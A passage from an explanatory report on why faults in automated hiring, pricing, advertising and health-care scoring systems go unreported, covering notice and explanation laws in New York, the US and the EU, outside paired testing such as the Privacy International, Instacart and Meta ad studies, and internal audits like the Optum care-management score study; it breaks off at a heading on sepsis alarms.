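DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may not be confirmed. They involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had found these companies through lists of published audits, so it checked only employers that had made some effort to comply, and not those that had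 posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when hardly anyone is in a position to complain. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

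The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer reviews of audits, with interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It declined to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. These recommendations were the most likely to help with hidden failures, because better complaint handling only helps people who already have something to report. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

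### What a notice can change

Few applicants in New York seem to have received a clear notice, so the city's experience is little guide to how applicants would behave if they all received one. The invented CV filter from earlier can give a rough idea. It wrongly rejects 2,000 applicants a year, and one of them complains. The table varies three of the steps between a wrongful rejection and a complaint, again with invented values. In every row, half of the applicants notice a bad outcome, and 40 per cent of those who know where to report it think reporting is worth the effort.

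| What applicants receive | See it as an error | Blame the system or its operator | Know where to report | Complaints from 2,000 wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rejection | 5% | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Notice that a filter was used | 5% | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| Notice with a place to complain | 5% | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| Notice, place to complain and reasons for the rejection | 50% | 100% | 100% | 200 |

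The second row shows the case for notice. With notice, an applicant who already suspects a mistake knows what may have caused it. Ten complaints are far more useful to the employer than one, because if six of them come from people with a gap in their employment history, someone may spot the fault. A notice that named the product would help more, because people rejected by different employers could discover that the same software screened them all. Lawyers and journalists could also use it, even if most applicants never read it.

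These gains assume that every applicant reads the notice. If only one in ten does, the expected number of complaints rises from one to about two. People already have too many of these statements to read. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that reading about companies' data practices would take each person hundreds of hours a year. The students also had trouble telling the hiring notices apart from privacy policies and diversity statements. Some documents they took for notices were statements that the employer did not use such software, or did not rely on it alone.

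A notice also does not help the 95 per cent who see a rejection but no error. It gives them nothing to compare their result with, and a line such as "we may use automated tools to assess applications" is equally true for applicants the filter judged correctly. Some people may even be reassured to read that an independent auditor has checked the tool.

Telling people about the AI would not make their complaints more accurate either. The filter correctly rejects 78,000 people a year, and about four of them complain anyway. If the notice makes them ten times as likely to complain too, the employer receives 40 mistaken complaints alongside ten justified ones. The proportion of justified complaints stays the same, but the employer has ten times as many to review, and if it dismissed them all, it would be right about four in five.

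### Reasons, and the record behind them

Giving reasons produces the largest increase in the table, because reasons can expose the error itself. In the earlier example, an applicant's profile omitted her most relevant job. She would know something was wrong if the employer told her she lacked recent experience in the field, but not if it told her only that software had assessed her.

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate. Employers that use such reports must give applicants a copy before rejecting them. This is why the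 applicants suing Eightfold want the court to treat its hiring scores as consumer reports.

Experience with credit reports suggests that these rights can generate a very large number of complaints. Credit reports are as hidden in daily life as hiring scores, yet credit and consumer reports were the subject of most complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. Credit repair firms and AI tools probably inflated the number, but many of the complaints still led to relief such as corrected data. But a borrower can check a credit report against her own memory of, for example, whether she missed a payment in March, while few job applicants could check a score of 2.1 for "fit" that way, even if they received it.

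Giving people reasons helps less against unequal treatment. A lender could truthfully tell a thousand people that their income was too low while applying a stricter threshold to one group. Each letter would look sound, and only someone who could compare the letters would notice the stricter threshold.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Organisations must also tell people that they make such decisions and provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

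The rule covers decisions made by automated means alone, so companies that supply scores could argue that it did not apply to them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency did not have to explain it. The same reasoning may apply to a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow, but an applicant would first need evidence of how the recruiters use it.

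In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result. That could be very useful for finding errors. For example, a job applicant who learns that she would have got through with two more years of experience can check whether the system missed two years of her work history.

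American states are adding disclosure duties for employers. Illinois has required notice of AI use in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 947, on software that employers use to discipline or dismiss staff. An employer that relied primarily on such software would have to tell the worker when announcing the decision and, if asked, describe the worker's data that it used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September 2026. This notice would reach workers when they have a particular decision to question, which is better than notice before they apply. But these workers would already know that they had lost something, and the bill would not cover rejected applicants.

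### Which EU rights apply now

The EU AI Act adds rights for people affected by high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Operators must tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them (Article 26). An affected person can ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86), and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a national authority (Article 85). *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for operators, notes that the right to an explanation covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

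The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to the amended *Article 113*, but the rules that define these high-risk systems, and most duties of their developers and operators, now begin on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the rights to an explanation and to complain. An applicant therefore formally has a right to an explanation today, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use to her before the rules defining those systems begin to apply in December 2027.

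| Legal tool | What it lets a person do | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Learn the main reasons for a refusal, see the credit report behind it and dispute errors | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision and contest it | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Learn that a high-risk system was involved in a decision | No, from 2 December 2027 |
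| AI Act, Article 86 | Ask the operator to explain the system's role | On paper, but probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Complain to a national authority about a breach | Yes, for the parts of the Act already in force |
| AI Act, public register | Look up high-risk systems | On paper, with the same difficulty as Article 86 |

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private employer could buy a CV filter in 2026 and, as long as nobody redesigns it, never have to give applicants a notice or explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

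The right to complain also needs somebody to receive the complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment, found that a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which national body would act as the contact point. Some disclosure duties did begin in August 2026, but they mainly concern chatbots and AI-generated content, the kinds of AI people were already most likely to notice.

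The public register also has gaps. Developers must list their high-risk systems and public authorities must list the ones they use, but private employers and banks do not have to. So a job applicant could look up a CV filter without learning which employers had bought it.

As in New York, some companies can decide that they are exempt. A developer may judge that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents into categories. The developer must still register the system, a duty the European Union kept in 2026 as "crucial" for public accountability. However, the EU removed the requirement to include a short summary of why the system qualifies for the exemption. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public will see only which exemption the developer chose. Systems that profile individuals cannot use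 this exemption, so most CV filters should not qualify.

### Has anyone tested whether notice works?

There seems to be no published experiment in which an organisation told a random half of the people affected about an AI system and then compared how many in each half contested its decisions. The health insurance figures described earlier provide indirect evidence. Patients on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims, even though patients know about a denial and have a formal way to appeal. Many of those denials may not have been worth an appeal, but the low rate is a reason not to expect much from notice alone.

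Field research on other hiring notices suggests that they can backfire. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Leibbrandt and List in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. They also cite research by Kang and colleagues in which such statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal information that then led to discrimination against them. A notice about AI might similarly discourage people from applying if they expect the software to treat them badly. Complaints could then fall, and the employer would have no record of the applicants it had lost.

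A large employer could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It could send half of its rejected applicants the usual letter, and the other half a letter that mentions the filter, gives the main reasons for the rejection and links to a form for requesting a review. It would check every complaint and count the justified ones in each group. With the invented filter, each group would contain about 1,000 people whom the filter had wrongly rejected. At the original reporting rate of 1 in 2,000, the employer would expect an average of 0.5 justified complaints from the first group. If the new letter raised the rate to 10 per cent, it would expect about 100 from the second, which would make the effect obvious.

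A weaker letter would be much harder to judge. If it only doubled the reporting rate, the employer would expect one justified complaint instead of half of one, and luck could easily hide or reverse the difference. When complaints are rare, a small improvement in the complaint process is nearly as hard to detect as a faulty filter. The employer could instead measure earlier steps, such as how many people opened the explanation or asked for a review. These counts would be larger, though a request for review does not mean that the filter was wrong.

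### When governments must list their own systems

Public inventories require the agency that runs an AI system to declare it, so people can look it up instead of having to uncover it themselves. But agencies must first recognise that a system counts, and they can fail badly at this.

A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report each year on automated systems that make or help make decisions with serious effects on people, such as those about access to housing, jobs or health care. In 2025 the state reported none. In June 2026 it reported six, according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. The six include systems that predict whether prisoners will reoffend, assess whether unemployment claims are fraudulent and detect AI-written student work.

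Most of the change seems to have come from the state asking agencies better questions. Its technology department said it found more systems because it evaluated agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with them to ask about their software. One of the six systems, the reoffending score COMPAS, had been in use in California's prisons for at least ten years. The zero in the 2025 report was therefore weak evidence that agencies had no such systems, just as a year without complaints to an employer is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

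The new total is probably still too low for California's public sector as a whole, because the law does not cover the courts or the University of California. The total also depends on officials' judgement, since they first flagged another six systems as high-risk and then decided they were not. CalMatters, the news organisation that first published Johnson's article, is compiling its own inventory of state and local systems and has asked readers for tips.

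New York City relies on similar self-reporting by its agencies, and some risk assessments are voluntary. In a 2026 follow-up to a 2023 audit, the State Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and no formal process for the public to raise concerns about them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office responded that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but a record number can still leave many out.

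Agencies can also leave a system out by deciding that it is not AI. When the Comptroller audited several New York State agencies, one had exempted its facial recognition software from its AI oversight for this reason, even though the state's definition of AI explicitly included such systems. An outsider reading that agency's list of AI systems would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

An accurate inventory would still not tell people that a system had made a mistake about them. The people most likely to use it are benefits advisers, lawyers, journalists and researchers. An adviser who knows that a department scores claims for fraud can ask whether the software flagged her client, and may notice when several clients have the same problem. But the city will only learn of the problem from her if someone there is ready to take her complaint. The Forum reported in 2023 that New York City's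 plans for handling complaints about its agencies' AI were unfinished. The City Council has since required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to evaluate agencies' tools and create a process for public complaints. By September the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

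## How can outsiders test a system they cannot see into?

Outsiders can test a hidden system by giving it many inputs that differ in only one respect and comparing the results. A rejected job applicant sees only the result for her own CV, so she can't tell whether she would have done better without the gap in her employment history. A tester can submit the same CV with and without the gap. If the version with the gap repeatedly does worse, the tester can conclude that the gap is probably the reason without knowing how the software works.

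Outsiders can test a system by submitting two versions of the same input and comparing the results. This doesn't depend on complaints, and the tester often doesn't need to know the correct result. For example, if two CVs differ only in an employment gap that shouldn't matter, they should get the same answer, whether or not the candidate deserves an interview. But the comparison misses errors that affect both versions equally. If a filter rejects a strong CV both with and without the gap, the tester sees no difference and may conclude that the filter works properly.

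### The same CV, ten times

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well each applicant matches a job. Applicants don't see these scores, so the testers signed up for free trials as an employer. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), they posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using text from their own past vacancies. One staff member applied to every legal officer advert with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist job. They also sent all ten copies of a CV to a single advert, and later repeated the ten-advert test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description.

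The scores for identical applications varied, as Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* describes.

| What the testers submitted repeatedly | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's own CV, Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's own CV, Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Legal officer's scripted video interview, Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |
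| Technologist's ChatGPT CV, Manatal | 55% | 78% |

Manatal scored the technologist's own CV more consistently, giving it 28 per cent in eight of ten attempts. The interview result is weaker evidence than the CV results because Talenteria's automated interviewer asked different follow-up questions and sometimes repeated itself.

Small differences in score matter when an employer sets a cut-off. Talenteria let employers automatically reject applicants who scored below a chosen number, and the testers chose 6. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below that. The software also applied the cut-off unreliably. It left those two applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7, and it rejected only two of the technologist applications although all of them had scored below 6. A real applicant applies once, so she would never learn that the same CV could have scored higher.

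The ChatGPT CVs did better than the staff's own, even though one had placeholder text in place of a degree. On Talenteria, the best ChatGPT CV beat the worst human-written one by 3.67 points, but comparing the two extremes exaggerates the typical difference. The CVs also differed in wording and detail, so we can't tell from this test which feature the software rewarded. Privacy International and Talenteria suspect it rewarded wording borrowed from the job description. To check, a tester would need two CVs with the same facts and layout, only one of which used the borrowed wording.

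Talenteria (2026) replied that human recruiters may also judge the same CV differently. That is a fair point, because Privacy International did not give the CV to ten recruiters for comparison. However, Talenteria presents consistency as a benefit of its software, so an employer could reasonably expect more consistent results than these. Manatal did not reply.

### How many pairs are enough?

When the scores of identical CVs can differ by more than a point, comparing one pair provides almost no evidence about discrimination. Suppose a tester suspects that the invented CV filter from earlier favours younger applicants. She creates 400 pairs of CVs that are identical except for dates, which suggest that one applicant is 30 and the other is 50. The results are as follows.

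| | Older version passes | Older version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Younger version passes** | 80 pairs | 40 pairs |
| **Younger version fails** | 20 pairs | 260 pairs |

The younger versions pass 120 times out of 400, or 30 per cent, and the older versions pass 100 times, or 25 per cent. The gap is five percentage points. It comes entirely from the 60 pairs in which the filter made different decisions, because the other 340 pairs add equally to both pass rates:

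gap = (40 − 20) ÷ 400 = 0.05

The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.038

The true gap is therefore probably between about 1.2 and 8.8 percentage points. The tester has good evidence that the filter favours younger applicants but only a rough idea of how strongly. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the margin of error would have been about 7.5 points, and she could not have ruled out chance as the explanation.

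She can also work out in advance how many pairs she needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap, at the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, she needs roughly

pairs ≈ 7.84 × share of pairs with different decisions ÷ gap²

If 15 per cent of pairs get different decisions, as in the table, detecting a five-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470 pairs, or 940 applications. If the filter is erratic, many more pairs will get different decisions by chance. In the worst case, where matching the CVs brings no benefit, 40 per cent of pairs would get different decisions at these pass rates, and she would need about 1,250 pairs. It is therefore worth sending some identical copies first, as Privacy International did, to find out how erratic the software is.

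Sending 940 invented applications to one employer would waste its recruiters' time, and somebody would probably notice. A tester can avoid this by using a trial account for the product, but then she learns how it behaves with her settings, not with any real employer's.

### Shopping at the same moment

Outsiders can test a live service with volunteers instead of invented customers. In September 2025 three US organisations tested the grocery platform Instacart this way: the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer group Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. Instacart had bought a company called Eversight in 2022, whose AI software let retailers experiment with prices. On its website, it told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

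Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at two Target and three Safeway stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. They sent in screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Because everyone shopped at the same time, ordinary price changes could not explain the differences between shoppers' prices. In the fifth test, the volunteers sat in one room about a mile from the store. The results looked like those of the other four, so the shoppers' locations could not explain the differences either.

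Of the 437 people who took part, 193 submitted usable records. About 74 per cent of items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items averaged 13 per cent above the lowest. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 per cent on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, the same groceries cost some volunteers $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93.

The volunteers were comfortable with technology and did not represent the US population, so the 74 per cent figure is uncertain as an estimate for all shoppers. This doesn't weaken the basic finding that prices differ, because two people seeing different prices at the same moment is enough to establish it.

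The estimate that these differences could cost a family $1,200 a year is shakier. It is 7 per cent of what Instacart says a household of four spends on groceries, so it compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to price groups at random, by product category and location. If so, most families would pay more for some things and less for others. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This fits the company's account, but a sample this small could miss a modest link.

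The findings came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform, saying it had listened to customer feedback. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that the company still lets retailers and brands test different discounts. By the time the price tests ended, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and Reuters had reported that the commission was investigating. New York's attorney general asked the company for information in January 2026. Fortune (2025) describes Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union as progressive advocacy groups, but the critics would probably have had little effect if Instacart had been able to deny the price differences.

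The test seems to have brought complaints back. Before December, a shopper who paid $4.79 for eggs had no reason to object, because she couldn't see that someone else was paying $3.99. Publishing other people's prices gave customers something to compare with their own. Instacart already knew about the price tests but lacked pressure to stop them. When a filter's operator does not know about its errors, an outside test could both reveal them and create pressure to fix them.

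### Paying to see who gets an advert

Someone who never sees a job advert can't know that software showed it to other people instead. But the advertiser gets a report on the audience, so researchers can study the software by buying adverts themselves. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. In most of their experiments, they kept the target audience, budget and timing the same and changed only the content.

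Facebook showed the adverts to very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 per cent Black. The researchers had not asked Facebook to favour any of these groups.

Facebook reported the gender and region of an advert's audience but not its race, so the researchers used region to infer race. They took public voter records from North Carolina, which include race, and uploaded a list of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. For the housing adverts, they also used a second list with the regions swapped, so that a regional preference for, say, luxury flats would not look like a racial difference.

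The researchers found two reasons for the skewed audiences. One was competition between advertisers, which can make some people more expensive to reach. When the researchers ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience was over 55 per cent men for the smallest budget and under 45 per cent men for the largest. The other reason was Facebook's own prediction of who would find an advert relevant.

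The researchers tested whether Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically by making some of them almost completely transparent. People saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. Among all US users, men made up about 60 per cent of the audience for adverts with an invisible picture of something stereotypically masculine, compared with about 45 per cent for stereotypically feminine pictures. Viewers could not have caused this difference by reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have been classifying them.

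Ali and colleagues accepted a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm, compared with 5 per cent in the CV example above. At 1 per cent, the CV tester would need about 700 pairs instead of 470. Large samples are much easier to collect with adverts, because a few dollars can buy hundreds of views. The researchers cautioned that their results showed only how their own adverts reached people, not how housing or job adverts in general did.

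### Testing the repair

The US government was already suing Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts when Ali and colleagues published their study, so the research was only one of several pressures on the company. In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled with the Justice Department. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. While a housing advert runs, the system adjusts Meta's bids so that the mix of people who see the advert is closer to the mix who could have seen it. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

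An official reviewer checks Meta's compliance using totals that Meta supplies, and does not run its own adverts. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system independently. They ran the same advert twice, once labelled as housing, which turned the system on, and once without. They did this 36 times with a budget of $20 per advert, so the main experiment cost at most $1,440 in advertising.

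The system reduced skew, measured as roughly the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. In all 18 tests of race, this share was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Gender skew needed less correction because the share was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests.

But the adverts reached about 10 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost about 12 per cent more. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert, both groups the researchers compared saw it less. A system can therefore become more equal by showing an opportunity to fewer people, which would be a poor result for people looking for a home.

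The voluntary extension also appeared weaker. The hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, and 43 to 44 per cent Black when the researchers labelled it as housing. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the audience was still 55 to 60 per cent Black. The researchers tested only one advert, repeated with three audiences, so the result is a reason to investigate further, not a measurement of Meta's job adverts in general.

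Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. The targets count views, not people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly equal. They also give every advert above a minimum size the same weight. One target allows a company to leave out 19 per cent of adverts. Using public data on political adverts, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest ones could exempt 79 per cent of all views. They did not find that Meta was doing this, and the official reviewer could check.

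The problem also occurs on Google. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search adverts to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 the adverts consistently went more to people whom Google had labelled male. The researchers then divided the budget between separate campaigns for different groups, including people whose gender Google had not guessed. This reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only people with a known gender.

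Without the study, the agency might have kept paying for a campaign that worked against its aim, and the women who missed the adverts would not have known there was anything to complain about. But the study depends on Google's gender labels, which may be wrong. Voter records are more reliable, but they are not available everywhere, and the experiments that use them may be too elaborate for an agency with a small budget.

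### Automated accounts and donated records

Search results and social media feeds depend partly on who is looking, so testers have to compare what different users see. One way is to create automated accounts that differ in only one characteristic, such as their stated age or what they have clicked on, and have them run the same searches at the same time. Testers also need some accounts that are identical in every way, because results can differ by chance.

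To find out why the electrician's listing ended up on the sixth page, a tester could have 200 automated accounts search for an electrician in her town, half with a history of looking for cheap work and half with a history of looking for urgent repairs. If the listing appears on the first page for one group and the sixth for the other, the website is probably ranking it according to the householder's past searches. If it is on the sixth page for everyone, the tester has found no difference between householders and would have to vary the listing instead, for instance by posting two versions with different wording.

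Testers can closely control automated accounts, but these may not behave like real householders. Testers can instead ask real people to donate records of what they saw, through a browser extension or as screenshots. Mozilla's RegretsReporter project, described earlier, worked this way. These records are more realistic, but volunteers may be unusual, and the records can reveal a lot about their private lives.

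Donated records also tend to show only what the system displayed. A thousand screenshots of first pages would not show the electrician who was left off them. To find wrongful rejections, the tester also needs a list of everything the system could have displayed. The 2015 study of Facebook's News Feed had such a list, which covered everything a user's friends had posted.

People sometimes organise tests of this kind themselves. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes how Twitter users noticed that the site's picture-cropping software might be racially biased. They posted about it, tested it together and persuaded the company to change how it used the software. Anyone could upload a picture and see how the software cropped it, so thousands of people were able to check for bias themselves. Job applicants cannot test a CV filter this way because they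 cannot see what it does with their CVs.

### Do results from a test apply to real use?

Companies often reply that a test was artificial. Talenteria objected that Privacy International had used a free trial without the guidance its customers typically receive. It said, for example, that its automatic screening questions were meant for strict requirements such as a work permit, but Privacy International had used one to ask which programming languages an applicant knew. An applicant who listed five languages, three of which were among the five expected, got one star out of four. The setup page had not explained the intended use, so a real employer could have made the same choice, but the test doesn't show how many do.

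Testers can reduce this problem by using real material. Privacy International used the actual careers of two employees, the Instacart volunteers looked at real groceries, and Corpus and Koenecke studied a campaign that was already running. But many things change at once in a live campaign, so it is harder to tell why the audience was skewed than in an experiment where only the picture changed.

A system may also have changed by the time the results appear. Talenteria said that it releases a new version about once a month and had replaced the GPT-4-generation OpenAI models used in the test with models from the GPT-5 family. It had also begun letting recruiters override a score. These changes may have solved the problem, but only another test could confirm it. Privacy International replied that an update does nothing for people the old version has already assessed, and that applicants for the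 same job could get different scores depending on whether they applied before or after the update.

Testers can keep a system update from skewing the comparison by submitting both versions of every input at the same moment, as in the Instacart study, so that the update affects both equally. Repeating the test every few months would show whether a gap between the results for the two versions is shrinking. Few outside groups can afford this, though the advertising study of Meta's repair suggests that the test itself need not be the main expense.

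### Permission to test

Outside testers usually work without the system owner's permission. Many websites forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, so a tester may lose access or face a legal threat. Testing credit or benefits systems is riskier, because an application with invented details could count as fraud.

The studies described here mostly avoided the problem by using the access any customer has. Privacy International signed up under its own name, Instacart's volunteers used ordinary accounts, and the advertising researchers paid for their adverts. Imana and colleagues also had to work around Meta's rule that housing adverts must carry a housing label. If they had left the label off a housing advert, Meta might have rejected it and their future adverts, so they put the label on adverts for other things. This let them turn the system on and off without breaking the rule, but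 it meant they never tested an actual housing advert.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares AI audits with audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Every established scheme it examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, for instance by entering a building or reading accounts. Outside testers of AI rarely have such access. Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that auditors need guaranteed access, protection against retaliation, and independence from the company they examine. Hired auditors, such as those who conduct New York's bias audits of hiring tools, may get better access, but the company that pays them can influence what they examine and publish.

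### Knowing what to look for

A tester has to suspect that a system exists before she can test it, and hidden systems give her little reason to. Instacart had advertised its pricing software to retailers, and researchers had already proposed that Facebook's delivery software might skew adverts. An employer that quietly uses a CV filter leaves no such clues. Raji and colleagues note that public inspections in other fields also tend to start with a complaint or a judgement about risk. If AI inspections also relied mainly on complaints, they would miss the systems that nobody complains about.

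Outsiders can choose which systems to test by how many people they affect and how serious an error would be, whether or not anyone has complained. For example, a regulator could test the five most widely used hiring products every year. Public registers of AI systems are incomplete, but they would help testers find systems to consider.

Testers also have to choose what to compare, and they can overlook something important for years. Raji and colleagues cite NIST's regular tests of facial recognition software. Before 2019, these tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, so NIST missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

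A tester with no particular suspicion can vary many things at once. She might give each of 2,000 CVs a random combination of 20 features, such as an employment gap, a foreign degree or an unusual layout, and estimate the effect of each feature from the same results. At a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm per feature, she should expect about one false alarm even if none of the 20 affects the filter's decisions. She would therefore need to retest any feature that appears to matter on new CVs, and she can still only find problems with features she thought to include.

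### Stages that outsiders can't reach

Even the best test can't show outsiders every part of a decision. Privacy International took the employer's role, so it could see the scores but not how real recruiters use them. A tester who applies to a real employer sees the final decision but can't tell whether the software or a recruiter made it. In advertising, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) points out that outsiders get only summary reports on who saw an advert. They can detect a skewed audience, but they can't follow the decision about any one person.

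The DWP's letter scanner would be almost impossible to test from outside. A tester could post invented letters that suggest the writer is at risk of suicide, but trained staff would spend time on them that real people need. The tester would see only any reply that arrived, not the scanner's labels or the daily list, and a slow reply might have nothing to do with the scanner. To find out how many vulnerable people it misses, someone would have to read a sample of the real letters it did not flag, and only the department can provide those.

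## What have audits of internal records found?

Audits of internal records have found serious faults that complaints had not exposed. At one US hospital, a score used to select patients for extra care favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients. At another, a sepsis alarm missed two-thirds of cases. Both studies checked the software's output against medical records, a source of ground truth that outside testers usually lack. The records that campaigners obtained in 2026 on AI in British asylum cases and in US Medicare are less conclusive. They show limited checking and long delays, but not how often the AI led to a wrong decision.

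### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. They often use software to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

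Patients with low scores did not know they had anything to complain about, because they had not applied for anything or been refused, and many had probably never heard of the programme. Doctors received prompts about patients the software ranked highly, but not about those it ranked too low. Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, but the researchers found that this corrected only a small part of the problem.

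The hospital gave the researchers the scores, the data used to calculate them and records of what later happened to each patient. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Selecting equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of the group above that threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

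The bias came from what the developer had trained the software to predict, since the software did not use race. The programme was for patients with the greatest need, but insurance records don't list need, so the developer used future medical costs as a stand-in. This is a proxy-target error, in which the model predicts the stand-in well but the stand-in differs from the real aim in a way that harms some people.

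A patient's cost depends on how sick they are and on how much care they receive for it:

cost = need × spending per unit of need

Suppose Black patients receive $80 of care for every $100 that equally sick white patients receive, perhaps because they find it harder to see a doctor. A Black patient must then be 25 per cent sicker than a white patient (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25) to have the same predicted cost and so get the same score. In the real data, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

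The researchers found the bias by comparing the score with patients' health. Comparing it with cost, which it was built to predict, would not have exposed the bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions.

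The developer, which press reports identified as Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate. The new target was an experiment, so its results do not show what each hospital went on to use. The study came out about six years after the earliest of its records.

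### Why doctors had not exposed a weak sepsis alarm

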